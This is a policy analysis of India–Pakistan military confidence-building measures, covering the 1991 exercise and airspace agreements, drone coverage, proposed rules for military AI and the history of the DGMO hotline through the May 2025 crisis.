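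Public warnings can partly fill the gap. In May 2026 Pakistan restricted low-altitude air corridors over two provinces from the 12th to the 14th and activated two firing ranges on its coast, according to Indian Defense News' *Pakistan’s Activates Multiple Restricted Air Corridors After India Successfully Tests Agni MIRV* (2026). Pakistan launched the Fatah-4 cruise missile on the 14th. If the restrictions were for that launch, India had some warning of it. But a public warning does not have to identify the weapon, and the 2005 agreement's distance rules do not apply to cruise missiles.

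### The 1991 agreement on military exercises

Large exercises worry a neighbour because troops who have assembled to train can also invade. During India's Brasstacks exercise of 1986–87, India and Pakistan both moved forces towards the border. The two governments defused the crisis in February 1987 by agreeing to pull troops out of one sector within 15 days, clear mines from the border, close temporary airfields and lower their navies' readiness, as the Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border* reported. Four years later they agreed on standing rules.

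Under the 1991 agreement on exercises, each side should avoid major exercises close to the other's territory, and if it holds one, it must follow certain rules and inform the other side. The notice periods range from 15 to 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). That is far longer than the three days for a missile test. Gathering a large force takes weeks, and a neighbour needs time to decide whether to move troops of its own.

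A naval exercise counts as major if six or more ships of at least frigate or destroyer size train together and enter the other country's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The Indian Express' *Pakistani ship collides with Indian vessel* quotes this threshold and Article 10, which requires the two navies' ships and submarines to stay three nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) apart in international waters.

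India accused Pakistan of breaking Article 10 in September 2026. It said that on the 15th a Pakistani naval ship, PNS Hunain, approached an Indian warship at high speed in the north Arabian Sea and caused a minor collision, which damaged only the Pakistani vessel. India had cited the same article in 2011, after two of the countries' warships touched in the Gulf of Aden, according to Mint's *What is Article 10?*

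The rule that ships stay at least three nautical miles apart binds both navies, so blame for the collision depends on which ship closed the distance. India's account was the only official one in the days that followed. Republic World's *Fine Print, Blunt Force*, an article very critical of Pakistan, noted that Islamabad had not publicly answered the treaty allegation. Judging by the protest, India considers the agreement binding, although Jaishankar had not named it in August. This does not prove that the two armies still give each other notice of exercises.

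### The 1991 agreement on airspace

The second agreement of April 1991, the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* (full text in PA-X, a database of peace agreements), limits how close military aircraft may fly to the other country's airspace. Combat aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres away from that airspace, including its air defence identification zone, where aircraft must identify themselves. The agreement counts fighters, bombers, reconnaissance planes, jet trainers and armed helicopters as combat aircraft. The limit falls to 5 kilometres for combat aircraft operating from eight named air bases near the border, four in each country.

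Unarmed transport planes, unarmed helicopters and light observation aircraft may fly as close as 1,000 metres to the border. They may go closer for surveys, supply drops and rescues if their government first tells the other side the type of aircraft, height, area and dates. The government does not need the other side's permission as long as the aircraft stay over its own territory. Each side must also give notice of air exercises near the border, even if it expects its aircraft to keep the required distances.

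Article 1 requires a prompt investigation and a report to the other air force if an aircraft crosses by mistake. But on 10 August 1999, Indian fighters shot down a Pakistani Atlantique naval patrol aircraft. India said the plane had flown 10 kilometres into Indian airspace, while Pakistan said it had stayed in its own, according to SME's *India says Pakistan violated airspace accord*. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, says the plane broke the 10-kilometre limit at least twice.

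Pakistan may have broken the agreement even if its account was true, because a patrol aircraft probably counts as a reconnaissance plane, and those had to stay at least 10 kilometres from Indian airspace. But the agreement does not authorise either side to shoot down an aircraft for coming too close.

### Whether the airspace rules cover drones

The text never mentions uncrewed aircraft, and its drafters probably did not have them in mind, since its form for requesting permission to fly over the other country requires the captain's name and the number of crew. But its wording can cover drones. Article 1 obliges both sides to prevent "air violations" without limiting these to any type of aircraft, and the distance rules classify aircraft by what they do. A large surveillance drone is a reconnaissance aircraft in the ordinary sense, so it should stay 10 kilometres away.

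It is less clear whether the agreement covers small drones flown by soldiers. The preamble refers to the two air forces, and the distance rules apply to military aircraft of "both the forces", so a government could argue that the rules don't cover an army quadcopter. India would find this argument awkward, because it applied the agreement to the Atlantique, a Pakistani navy aircraft.

Pakistan has argued that the two 1991 agreements cover drones. After its troops brought down what it called an Indian spy drone in July 2015, it protested that the flight had violated both agreements, according to *Pakistan Lodges Protest with Indian High Commissioner over Drone and Ceasefire Violations* (2015), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. HuffPost India's *Pakistan Summons Indian Envoy Over 'Spy' Drone* (2015) reported that India's army and air force denied losing a drone. The denial let India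 avoid the legal question. In 2020 Pakistan's military said that an Indian quadcopter 600 metres inside Pakistani territory had violated the "existing air agreement", according to The News International's *Pakistan shoots down intruder Indian drone*.

Pakistani arguments have not always relied on the agreement. *Legal Implications of India's Military UAV Operations over Pakistan* (Sohail, 2025) bases its case against India's drone flights during the May 2025 crisis on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and on general international law. On the Indian side, the army chief called Pakistani drone flights over Indian-held Kashmir unacceptable in January 2026 and said that the two countries' heads of military operations had spoken that day, according to AFP's *India accuses Pakistan of cross-border drone incursions in Kashmir* (2026).

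The best reading of the 1991 agreement is that a military drone breaks it by crossing the border, and that a large surveillance drone must also stay at least 10 kilometres from the border. India has not publicly accepted either point. The Diplomat (2025) predicted that cross-border drone flights would become routine and argued that only new bilateral measures could prevent serious trouble. A joint statement that the agreement covers drones would be a simpler start, but the two armies would probably want a shorter distance for quadcopters. Many can fly only a few kilometres, so a 10-kilometre limit would stop soldiers from using them to watch the Line of Control.

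## Advance notice and rules for military AI

The 1991 airspace agreement limits where a military drone may fly, whether a soldier or a computer steers it. The measures considered here for military AI itself are all proposals, and most would apply to states in general.

### What each side says it fields

*AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a 2026 commentary by independent analyst Sahar Khan for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, describes the Indian and Pakistani armed forces. In 2019 India created a Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, and an agency to spread AI through the armed forces. Khan writes that India's forces now have automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems. India has also tested loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it.

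Pakistan has fewer resources but similar ambitions. Its air force has set up AI research centres, and in February 2026 it completed "Golden Eagle", an exercise focused on AI-enabled operations, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions. The army is investing in AI for surveillance, cyber operations and drones, mainly to counter India's growing technological lead.

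Much of this evidence consists of programmes, tests and exercises, which show which capabilities the armed forces want but not how well the systems would work in a war. The clearest official account of current use concerns analysis. Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports a speech on 20 February 2026 in which Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal of the Indian Army described operations rooms where AI analyses information in real time. He said the speed of this information puts commanders under immense time pressure.

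India and Pakistan both used drones in the fighting of May 2025, but that does not show whether software or soldiers chose the targets. Khan says that India has used Israeli-made Herons and that Pakistan has used Turkish TB2s and Chinese CH-4s, but the model names don't show how much AI was on board. AI was also used to generate deepfakes and disinformation that spread during the fighting, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

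Claims about military AI deserve some suspicion, even when they come from the armed forces that own it. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Responsible AI in the Military* (United Service Institution of India, 2026), Anand and Nagaich, a retired Indian major general and a colonel, warn that the capabilities of military AI are often exaggerated.

### Why software is harder to announce than a missile

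Unlike a missile test, a software update involves no launch that a neighbour could detect, and India could install new targeting software on a hundred drones overnight. A rule requiring notice of every update would produce more notices than the other side could review. If the rule covered only important updates, each government would decide for itself which ones were important.

The same drone can also be autonomous on one flight and under remote control on the next. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss this problem in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and point out that even the operators of automated systems have sometimes misunderstood what their own machines were doing, which has led to accidents. A foreign observer knows less than the operator, so if an Indian drone fired on a Pakistani post, Pakistan might not be able to tell whether someone had ordered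 the attack or the drone had malfunctioned.

Governments do not share a definition of autonomy. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomy as a spectrum and suggests that early talks between states could focus on defining it. Without a shared definition, India and Pakistan could sign a rule on "autonomous drones" and then disagree about which of their drones it covered.

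Disclosure can also expose weaknesses. AI systems often fail in conditions that differ from their training data. If India revealed that it had trained a vehicle-recognition system mainly on images of the desert, Pakistan would have a good idea of how to defeat it in the mountains of Kashmir. According to SIPRI (2025), states have a further incentive for secrecy because developers often cannot fully explain the technology and because it could affect every part of warfare. The missile-test notice avoids exposing weaknesses because it gives only dates, but a notice that gave only the dates of a software update would be useless.

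### Whether unverifiable promises build confidence

Anand and Nagaich distinguish capability-based measures, which disclose what AI systems a state has, from behaviour-based measures, which concern how it will act in a given situation. They think it "utopian" to expect hostile states to declare their real capabilities but consider agreements on behaviour achievable. They are not entirely consistent, since they also recommend that states voluntarily disclose major military AI applications and breakthroughs.

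A sceptic would go further and say that promises about software build no confidence at all. Pakistan cannot inspect the code in an Indian drone, and a dishonest Indian government would give the same assurances about it as an honest one. Shoker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that a state that held back its own military AI because it trusted a rival's promise would be exposed if the rival cheated.

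They answer that other states can observe how a machine behaves even when they cannot examine its program. Pakistan does not need the code of an Indian drone to see that it crossed the border, approached a ship or fired first. An agreement can therefore regulate those actions without regulating the software.

This works for some rules. Pakistan could check a promise that drones would stay 10 kilometres from the border, but not a promise to use only well-tested software. Observation is also easier at sea than along the Line of Control, where, as Khan notes, hidden launch sites and proxy groups can make it hard to tell whose drone it was. And a drone that behaved well all year could behave differently after its next update. Rules on behaviour can make accidental clashes less likely in peacetime, but they are little guide to how the same machines would act in a war.

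### Who proposes what

Khan's are the only main proposals specifically for India and Pakistan. Horowitz and Scharre offer theirs to states generally, as ideas for further study rather than recommendations. Anand and Nagaich also write for states in general and do not mention Pakistan. Su and colleagues focus on nuclear-armed states.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Participants considered foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and addressed AI companies as well as governments. The measures they listed included sharing information about incidents, jointly testing models for faults, and watermarking AI-generated content. These measures would be better suited to dealing with deepfakes like those of May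 2025 than with drones over Kashmir.

A UNIDIR exercise offers some evidence of what governments would accept. In May 2024, delegates from a range of countries scored measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely effect. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, July 2024) reports the results. Regular talks between armed forces about situations that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for effect, while a code of conduct for autonomous weapons scored 3.0 and 3.2. The most acceptable measure, at 3.7, was a public commitment to write a national AI strategy, which would require very little of a rival. The delegates were few and anonymous, so the scores do not show what India or Pakistan thinks.

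The table puts the four questions to six proposals that the two countries could adopt between themselves.

| Proposal | Trigger | What a state discloses | How the rival can check | Why a state might comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of drone exercises near the border | A planned exercise | Dates, area and number of aircraft | Radar and other surveillance | The neighbour is less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack |
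| Marking of autonomous vehicles | Each deployment | Whether the vehicle is operating autonomously | It can see the marking but not whether it is true | Nearby crews know what to expect |
| Rules for encounters | A meeting between the two forces | The conduct each side should expect | Watching and recording the encounter | Fewer collisions and mistaken shots |
| Exchange of testing practices | A fixed date, such as an annual meeting | Procedures, and perhaps some results | Hardly at all | Fewer accidents involving either side's systems |
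| Second confirmation in air defence | An ambiguous alert | The existence of the rule | Hardly at all | Protection for its own aircraft and for airliners |
| Human control of nuclear use | A joint declaration | Who may order a nuclear launch | Hardly at all | Low cost if it is already the practice |

### Notice of drone exercises

India and Pakistan already have a duty to announce major military exercises, and they could extend it to drone exercises. Deciding which exercises count would be difficult. A threshold based on autonomy would fail because the neighbour could not see how autonomous the drones were, so a threshold based on the number of aircraft would be better.

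For example, each side might give three days' notice of any exercise that put more than 20 drones in the air at once within 20 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control. These figures are illustrative. The notice would state the dates, the area and the largest number of drones that would fly at once. If Pakistan repeated part of Golden Eagle near the border, India would know that a swarm over a given district was probably an exercise. As with missile tests, a rule keeping the drones a fixed distance from the border would stop either side from using a notice as cover for an attack.

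The notice would not mention software, so it would not reveal any weakness in the software. But the army giving notice would lose some surprise. Because small drones are hard to detect, an army that expected its neighbour to miss the exercise might prefer to stay silent, as both countries do with cruise missiles. Armies are more likely to comply when the swarm is large, because the other side would probably notice it and might shoot at it.

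The rule should exclude routine patrols. Soldiers who use quadcopters every day to watch the Line of Control could not announce each flight three days ahead, and neither army would want to tell the other when it was watching.

### Marking autonomous vehicles

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that armed forces could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. They compare this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show another aircraft the missiles underneath. The idea is weaker than the comparison suggests, because the other pilot can see the missiles themselves, while a light doesn't prove that a vehicle is autonomous.

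A state might falsely mark a remotely piloted drone as autonomous so that it could blame a deliberate intrusion on a software fault. Horowitz and Scharre recognise that states would need strong incentives to mark systems honestly, and they warn that a signal which others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

Marking would be of little use over Kashmir, because a country is unlikely to mark a drone it sends to spy. It could work better at sea, where navies have good reason to show that a patrol boat has nobody on board. Other captains need to know that the boat may not answer the radio or manoeuvre as a crewed ship would. The marking could simply say "uncrewed", which is easier to define and check than "autonomous".

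### Rules for encounters

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. It restricted risky manoeuvres and harassment, set up ways to signal naval movements, and provided for regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" covering uncrewed vehicles, especially in the air and at sea. Su and colleagues recommend the 1972 agreement and a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities as models.

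Suppose an uncrewed Indian patrol boat meets a Pakistani frigate in the Arabian Sea. Under an agreement covering uncrewed vessels, the boat would broadcast that it was uncrewed and avoid manoeuvres that looked like an attack. It would also stay at least three nautical miles away, as the 1991 agreement already requires of naval ships. The frigate would keep the same distance and avoid such manoeuvres too. Its crew could observe whether the boat was following these rules without knowing anything about the boat's software. If the boat came too close, the two navies could compare radar records at their next consultation, though India and Pakistan would first have to start holding such meetings.

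The best rules of this kind would need little enforcement because breaking them would hurt the violator. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the ban on refusing to take prisoners, because an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives the enemy a reason to fight to the death. They suggest that each side could announce that its autonomous vehicles would fire only if fired upon. If both kept to this, neither side's vehicles would start a fight.

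That suggestion is flawed if software decides whether an attack has taken place. A faulty sensor might register a shot that nobody fired. The vehicle would then fire back, and the other side's vehicle would respond to a real shot. Horowitz and Scharre themselves note that simple algorithms have interacted in unexpected ways in financial markets. India and Pakistan could reduce the danger by requiring a person to approve return fire in peacetime, though they might lose a vehicle while it waited for approval.

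An agreement could also cover autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled. Drones are sometimes made autonomous so that they can continue a mission after losing radio contact, but a government that agreed to a ceasefire could not stop a drone that had lost contact. In a crisis like that of May 2025, a loitering munition launched minutes before a ceasefire might strike after the ceasefire began. India and Pakistan could require such weapons to return, land or disable themselves after a set time without contact. Neither country could test this feature in the other's weapons, but both would benefit from it whenever they wanted a ceasefire to hold.

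Horowitz and Scharre also consider closing some areas to autonomous systems. Governments may resist this where territory is in dispute, because staying out could look like giving up a claim. Horowitz and Scharre think the idea has the best chance where the states already agree on which area is in dispute and have some military rules for it. The Line of Control partly meets these conditions. But observers cannot reliably tell autonomous drones from remotely piloted ones, so a closed zone would have to exclude both, and neither army would readily give up drone surveillance of the other's positions.

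Encounter rules elsewhere have a mixed record. The 1972 agreement has a good reputation, but incidents between American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. Rules also fail when they put a weapon at a serious disadvantage. Under the old law of naval warfare, submarines were supposed to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack, and in the First World War this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. In the first days of a war between them, India and Pakistan would probably abandon a rule that made drones easy to shoot down.

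### Sharing testing practices

States could tell each other how they test military AI without revealing how the systems work. India, for example, could share its framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. According to the law firm JSA, India's Defence Research and Development Organisation introduced the framework in 2024 and based it on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Rediff's *AI in Defence* reports that Shinghal also wants AI systems to go through certification and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as an enemy would.

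In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues recommend that countries that have endorsed an American declaration on responsible military AI exchange red-team findings and test results. They think this would be especially useful after an accident, because a state's claim that its machine had malfunctioned would be easier to believe if it had already disclosed the fault responsible.

Such disclosure is reasonable between friendly countries but risky between India and Pakistan. If India told Pakistan that a certain radio signal confused its drones, Pakistan could use the signal in the next crisis. India could wait until it had fixed the fault, but then the disclosure would no longer help explain an accident.

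The proposals also differ on whether safety can be separated from military performance. Shoker and colleagues argued in 2023 that research on the two is largely separate, so states and companies could share work on safety while protecting their best capabilities. Horowitz and Scharre worry that helping a rival test its systems would give it more effective weapons. Their concern is more convincing for weapons, because reliable target identification makes a drone both safer and more effective against the enemy.

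India and Pakistan could still exchange general procedures, such as who must approve a system and whether it must be retested after a major update. In the UNIDIR survey, sharing good practice in testing scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for effect. The lower score for effect seems right, since neither government could find out whether the other followed its own procedures.

### A second check before air defences fire

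Khan proposes that both armed forces adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences. When an alert was ambiguous, the system would need a second confirmation before it could attack a wider range of targets.

For example, an Indian battery might be allowed to shoot down small drones automatically during a border clash. Its radar might then detect a larger, faster object that could be a combat aircraft, an airliner or a false signal created by Pakistani jamming. Under the rule, the battery could keep attacking small drones but would need confirmation from another sensor or a separate command post before it fired at the new object.

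The confirmation has to be independent, as the case of Iran Air Flight 655 shows. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged it to be civilian but said nothing because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement. Aegis later corrected its identification, but the operators kept relying on the first one. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, prevented the nearby commander from acting as a check.

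The rule would delay a response, and air defences may have only seconds to act. An attacker who knew exactly what caused the pause could also create ambiguous signals on purpose. Both governments should therefore announce that they have such a rule but keep its details secret.

Neither India nor Pakistan could verify that the other had adopted the rule, but this matters less than it does for most promises because an army that checks before firing also protects its own pilots. Anand and Nagaich mention Ukrainian losses to Ukraine's own AI-enabled Bumblebee system as a reason for caution. India would have grounds to adopt the rule even if it thought Pakistan was lying, and Pakistan would benefit even without an agreement.

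### Human control over nuclear weapons

Khan's simplest proposal is for India and Pakistan to publicly reaffirm that people will keep control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Neither government has shown support for handing that decision to a machine. The United States and China set a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

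The statement would fit India's existing arrangements, under which only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise a nuclear strike, on advice from an executive council. Even so, Su and colleagues found that India had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. A joint statement would supply one and require India to give up little.

A government might still refuse if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack. A system that retaliated automatically could deter such an attack, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one called Perimeter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries are less likely to take such risks with AI when they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. By that reasoning, Pakistan would have more cause to automate retaliation if AI-assisted surveillance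 helped India track Pakistan's mobile missiles. There is no public evidence that Pakistan wants an automatic system.

States could not verify a promise of human control, but Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do little harm. A state would normally make the promise only if it already intended to keep people in charge, so it would give up nothing by trusting a rival that lied. This argument also suggests that the promise would change little.

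Its greater weakness is that it covers only the final decision. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and Pakistan's leaders had four minutes to respond, they could order a launch without breaking Pakistan's promise, because people would have made the decision. This risk predates modern AI. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack.

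Su and colleagues therefore want states to specify which earlier steps must remain under human control, including warning, targeting and advice to leaders. Some experts they cite say that without such detail, a pledge of human control offers "little more than an illusion of safety". Human control of these steps matters for India, which some analysts believe is developing the ability to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. India has reportedly discussed buying a long-range warning radar from Russia, although Su and colleagues know of no direct link between AI and such efforts.

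A better joint statement would add that neither country would launch nuclear weapons based on an AI-generated warning alone. It could also rule out nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and submarines. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country that had deployed such a weapon, and a ban is easier to accept before armed forces have invested in what it prohibits. Khan also suggests an informal understanding that neither side would use cyber operations against systems closely connected to nuclear command. If those systems failed during a crisis, leaders might think that an attack on their nuclear forces had begun.

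### What the two governments are likely to accept

Pakistan wants legally binding international limits on autonomous weapons and argues that people must keep meaningful control of them. Puscas reports that in a 2023 proposal to the UN talks on these weapons, Pakistan said confidence-building measures complement binding rules but do not replace them. In a paper submitted the following year, Pakistan listed restrictions on the weapons and called for each country to have a way to investigate misuse.

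India takes part in the same talks but resists a general ban. It prefers flexible, non-binding norms and says the existing law of war can govern the technology. In December 2023 it was one of the few states to vote against General Assembly resolution 78/241, which called for urgent attention to autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

These positions broadly match each side's interests. Pakistan has less money to spend on military AI, so a rule that limited everyone would narrow India's advantage. India has more to lose from such a rule and must also plan for a conflict with China.

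India and Pakistan have also acted differently at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul. *Military AI And Urgency Of Guardrails*, a StriveEdge IAS study guide for Indian civil-service candidates, says India did not. It also says India abstained from REAIM declarations more generally, which may include the one from the February 2026 summit in Spain, but the guide is a weak source. Pakistan's decision in Spain is unconfirmed.

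The Blueprint is not legally binding, so if the guide is right, India objects to more than binding treaties. India may dislike having a large group of countries set standards for its armed forces. A bilateral agreement would avoid that problem and would also suit two countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its meetings.

Pakistan would likely object that a modest agreement with India could weaken its case for a global treaty. The UNIDIR survey similarly found that some states may see a voluntary code of conduct as undermining their demand for binding law. India and Pakistan could address this objection by stating in the agreement that it does not affect either side's position in the UN talks. India would be more likely to accept limits tied to a place than limits on a type of weapon. A rule that kept drones away from the Line of Control would leave India free to use the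 same drones on its border with China.

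## Military hotlines and their use in crises

Rules on notice and distance cover only the events their drafters foresaw. When a helicopter strays across the Line of Control or a ceasefire breaks down, officers on the two sides have to talk about what happened. India and Pakistan have agreed on several hotlines, but only the DGMO hotline, which connects their heads of military operations, has carried regular calls through wars and standoffs.

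### The line between the DGMOs

Most accounts date the DGMO hotline to the end of the 1971 war, but *Pakistan and India* (Rafi uz Zaman Khan, 2002) dates it to 1965, and the news site Nukta dates it to 1990. The 1990 date probably reflects a change in how the armies used the line. According to *Hotline Communication* (Singh, 2014), they used it only intermittently until December 1990, when they agreed to speak every week, if only to exchange routine information. By then they had not used it during two crises, in 1987 and in the spring of 1990.

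The India-Pakistan military hotline is an encrypted landline between the two army headquarters, in New Delhi and Rawalpindi. It works only from the offices of the two directors general of military operations (DGMOs), according to Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025). The officers are scheduled to speak at 10 a.m. every Tuesday, and either can ask for another call in an emergency.

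A director general of military operations (DGMO) plans and runs operations and briefs the army chief, so he knows the troops' positions and orders, but he does not decide whether to start or stop a war. Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline* quotes Anil Bhatt, a former Indian DGMO, calling the system "not defined in books, but effective in practice". Because the system is informal, the officers can discuss almost anything, but they also seem to have no rule on how quickly they must answer.

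Sources disagree about how much the two armies used the hotline during the Kargil conflict of 1999, which began after Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control. Singh says they used it sporadically at best. V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, wrote that India deliberately kept the weekly Tuesday calls going. Malik is the better witness, since he helped run the war. Dawn reported at the time that the weekly call also took place in January 2002, during another long standoff.

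### The other lines

| Line | Agreed | Main purpose | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGMOs | After the 1971 war | Firing, troop movements and ceasefires | Weekly, usually on Tuesdays |
| Local commanders | Before 1999 | Border crossings and local disputes | As needed; current frequency unclear |
| Prime ministers | 1989 | Direct political contact | Rare; no use in the 2019 crisis |
| Foreign secretaries | 2004 | Preventing nuclear misunderstandings | None in a crisis up to May 2024 |
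| Coast guards | 2005 | Fishermen who stray across the sea boundary | Current frequency unclear |
| Home and interior secretaries | 2011 | Warnings of terrorist attacks | Current frequency unclear |

Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto opened the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers in 1989. Their successors had to revive it in 1990 and again in 1997 (Kanwal, 2016, *Posturing to Dialogue*). India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, used it more than once early in the Kargil conflict. But in 2019, after Indian aircraft struck inside Pakistan at Balakot, Prime Minister Imran Khan conveyed through diplomats that he wanted to talk to Narendra Modi (Sethi, 2024, *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*).

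The 2004 hotline connects the foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan, the most senior officials in their foreign ministries. Although it has an explicitly nuclear purpose, neither country used it even when an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, as the Stimson Center noted. As of May 2020, the two countries had no direct link between their nuclear command authorities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

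The 2011 line was meant to carry warnings of terrorist attacks in real time. Singh reports that Pakistani analysts welcomed it as a concession, while Indian analysts doubted its value because Pakistan could always later claim it had not known of an attack.

The hotline between the Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) probably survives partly because its use is routine. The DGMOs speak every Tuesday, even when they have nothing to report, whereas a call between prime ministers is a political event that either may have to defend at home.

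### What a call can and cannot do

In October 2011, an Indian army helicopter strayed over the Line of Control in bad weather and had to land at Skardu, in Pakistani-held territory. The two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) spoke over the hotline, while India's foreign ministry used diplomatic channels. Pakistan accepted that the crossing was an accident and let the helicopter fly home with everyone on board. In 1999, India had shot down a Pakistani patrol aircraft in a border incident in which the two sides disputed whether the plane had crossed into India.

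Militaries can also use hotline calls to make a proposal and settle its details. After Pakistan's government decided to withdraw from Kargil, the DGMOs arranged a meeting at the Attari border post on 11 July 1999 and agreed on a deadline of 16 July. Pakistan then asked for more time, and according to Kanwal, a retired Indian brigadier, small groups of its soldiers held out until 25 July.

Officers cannot confirm over a hotline that the other side is telling the truth. Early in the Kargil conflict, Pakistan's DGMO claimed not to know about the intrusions, which Malik regarded as "feigned ignorance". Malik still found the calls useful because the Pakistani tone changed after India began using air power. After gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri in 2016, India's DGMO asked for a call, but the two officers could not settle where the attackers had come from. Pakistan's DGMO ruled out infiltration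 from Pakistan and requested actionable intelligence, according to the Pakistani military's account in Aaj English TV's *Pakistan and Indian army DGMO's establish hotline contact*.

A dedicated line at least shows which office is calling. In 2008, amid the tension that followed the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as an Indian leader got through to Pakistan's leadership. Sethi cites this episode to show why leaders need predictable procedures for contacting each other. Impersonating a Director General of Military Operations (DGMO) would be much harder on a line that connects only two offices.

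The other side may also refuse to answer. When hijackers seized an airliner flying from Nepal in December 1999, India's Director General of Military Operations did not respond on the hotline, according to Khan, a Pakistani colonel. Khan relies on a Pakistani brigadier, who concluded that India used the line only when it suited India. But Khan concedes that Pakistan's own use "leaves much to be desired".

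### The ceasefires of 2018 and 2021

The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations (DGMOs) made almost the same promise twice within three years. In 2018, India's DGMO, Anil Chauhan, and his Pakistani counterpart agreed to observe a 2003 ceasefire along the Line of Control "in letter and spirit", as Scroll.in's *Indian and Pakistani armies agree to implement 2003 ceasefire* reported. They also set up a special hotline, but the truce soon failed.

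In February 2021, their successors issued a joint statement promising "strict observance of all agreements, understandings and cease firing" along the Line of Control and elsewhere, from midnight on 24–25 February. *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), published by CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, quotes the text. The ceasefire was still holding in June 2024, when Sethi wrote, and large-scale fighting did not resume until the 2025 crisis.

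The wording does not explain why one lasted and the other did not, a question that USIP's *2021 India-Pakistan Ceasefire* (2024) examines. Support from more senior officials is probably part of the explanation. According to The Indian Express, it emerged in early 2021 that India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, had been in contact with his Pakistani counterpart, Moeed Yusuf, and with Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa.

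Earlier secret contacts between India and Pakistan had not produced a lasting ceasefire. Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, met an earlier Pakistani adviser several times between 2015 and 2018, mostly in Bangkok. Support from the prime ministers had not been enough either. In 2013 they decided that the two countries' directors general of military operations should meet in person. The meeting, held at Wagah on Christmas Eve, was cordial, but the ceasefire the two officers agreed on did not last. The 2021 ceasefire may have lasted longer because General Bajwa, Pakistan's army chief, was involved and commanded soldiers who had to stop firing, but one case is weak evidence.

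### The calls of May 2025

Indian officials told The Indian Express that the DGMO hotline was the only channel still operating between the two governments after the Pahalgam attack. India carried out its first strikes early on 7 May. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's DGMO, said after the fighting that he had then tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, but that Pakistan had rebuffed him and warned of a severe response.

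Pakistan's military spokesman told reporters on 11 May that India had asked for a ceasefire after those first strikes and that Pakistan had refused to discuss one until it had retaliated. In both accounts, India made contact and Pakistan put off talking, but they differ on whether India was explaining an attack or asking for the fighting to stop.

The fullest account of 10 May comes from Chauhan, by then chief of defence staff, India's most senior military post. He retired in May 2026 and described the day at two public events that August. He said that India hit several Pakistani air bases between about midnight and 5 a.m., and that Pakistan attacked Indian targets from 1 a.m. until about 9 a.m. Pakistan then called on the DGMO hotline at "around 9 or 9.30", according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*.

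India did not take up the request until the afternoon, and the strikes went on in the meantime. Chauhan said that India had carried out less than half of its planned strikes and wanted the victory to be "more decisive", according to India TV's *'Pakistan wanted a ceasefire, India kept it waiting'*. In a lecture on 25 August, he said that Pakistan called at about 10 a.m. and that India's DGMO was not available until about 3 p.m., according to Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026).

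The DGMOs finally spoke at 3.35 p.m. They agreed that both sides would stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. Within hours, firing and other violations broke out along the border. India sent a message over the hotline threatening a "fierce and punitive" response if the violations continued, and they stopped. On 12 May, the two officers spoke again and agreed to consider reducing troop numbers near the border.

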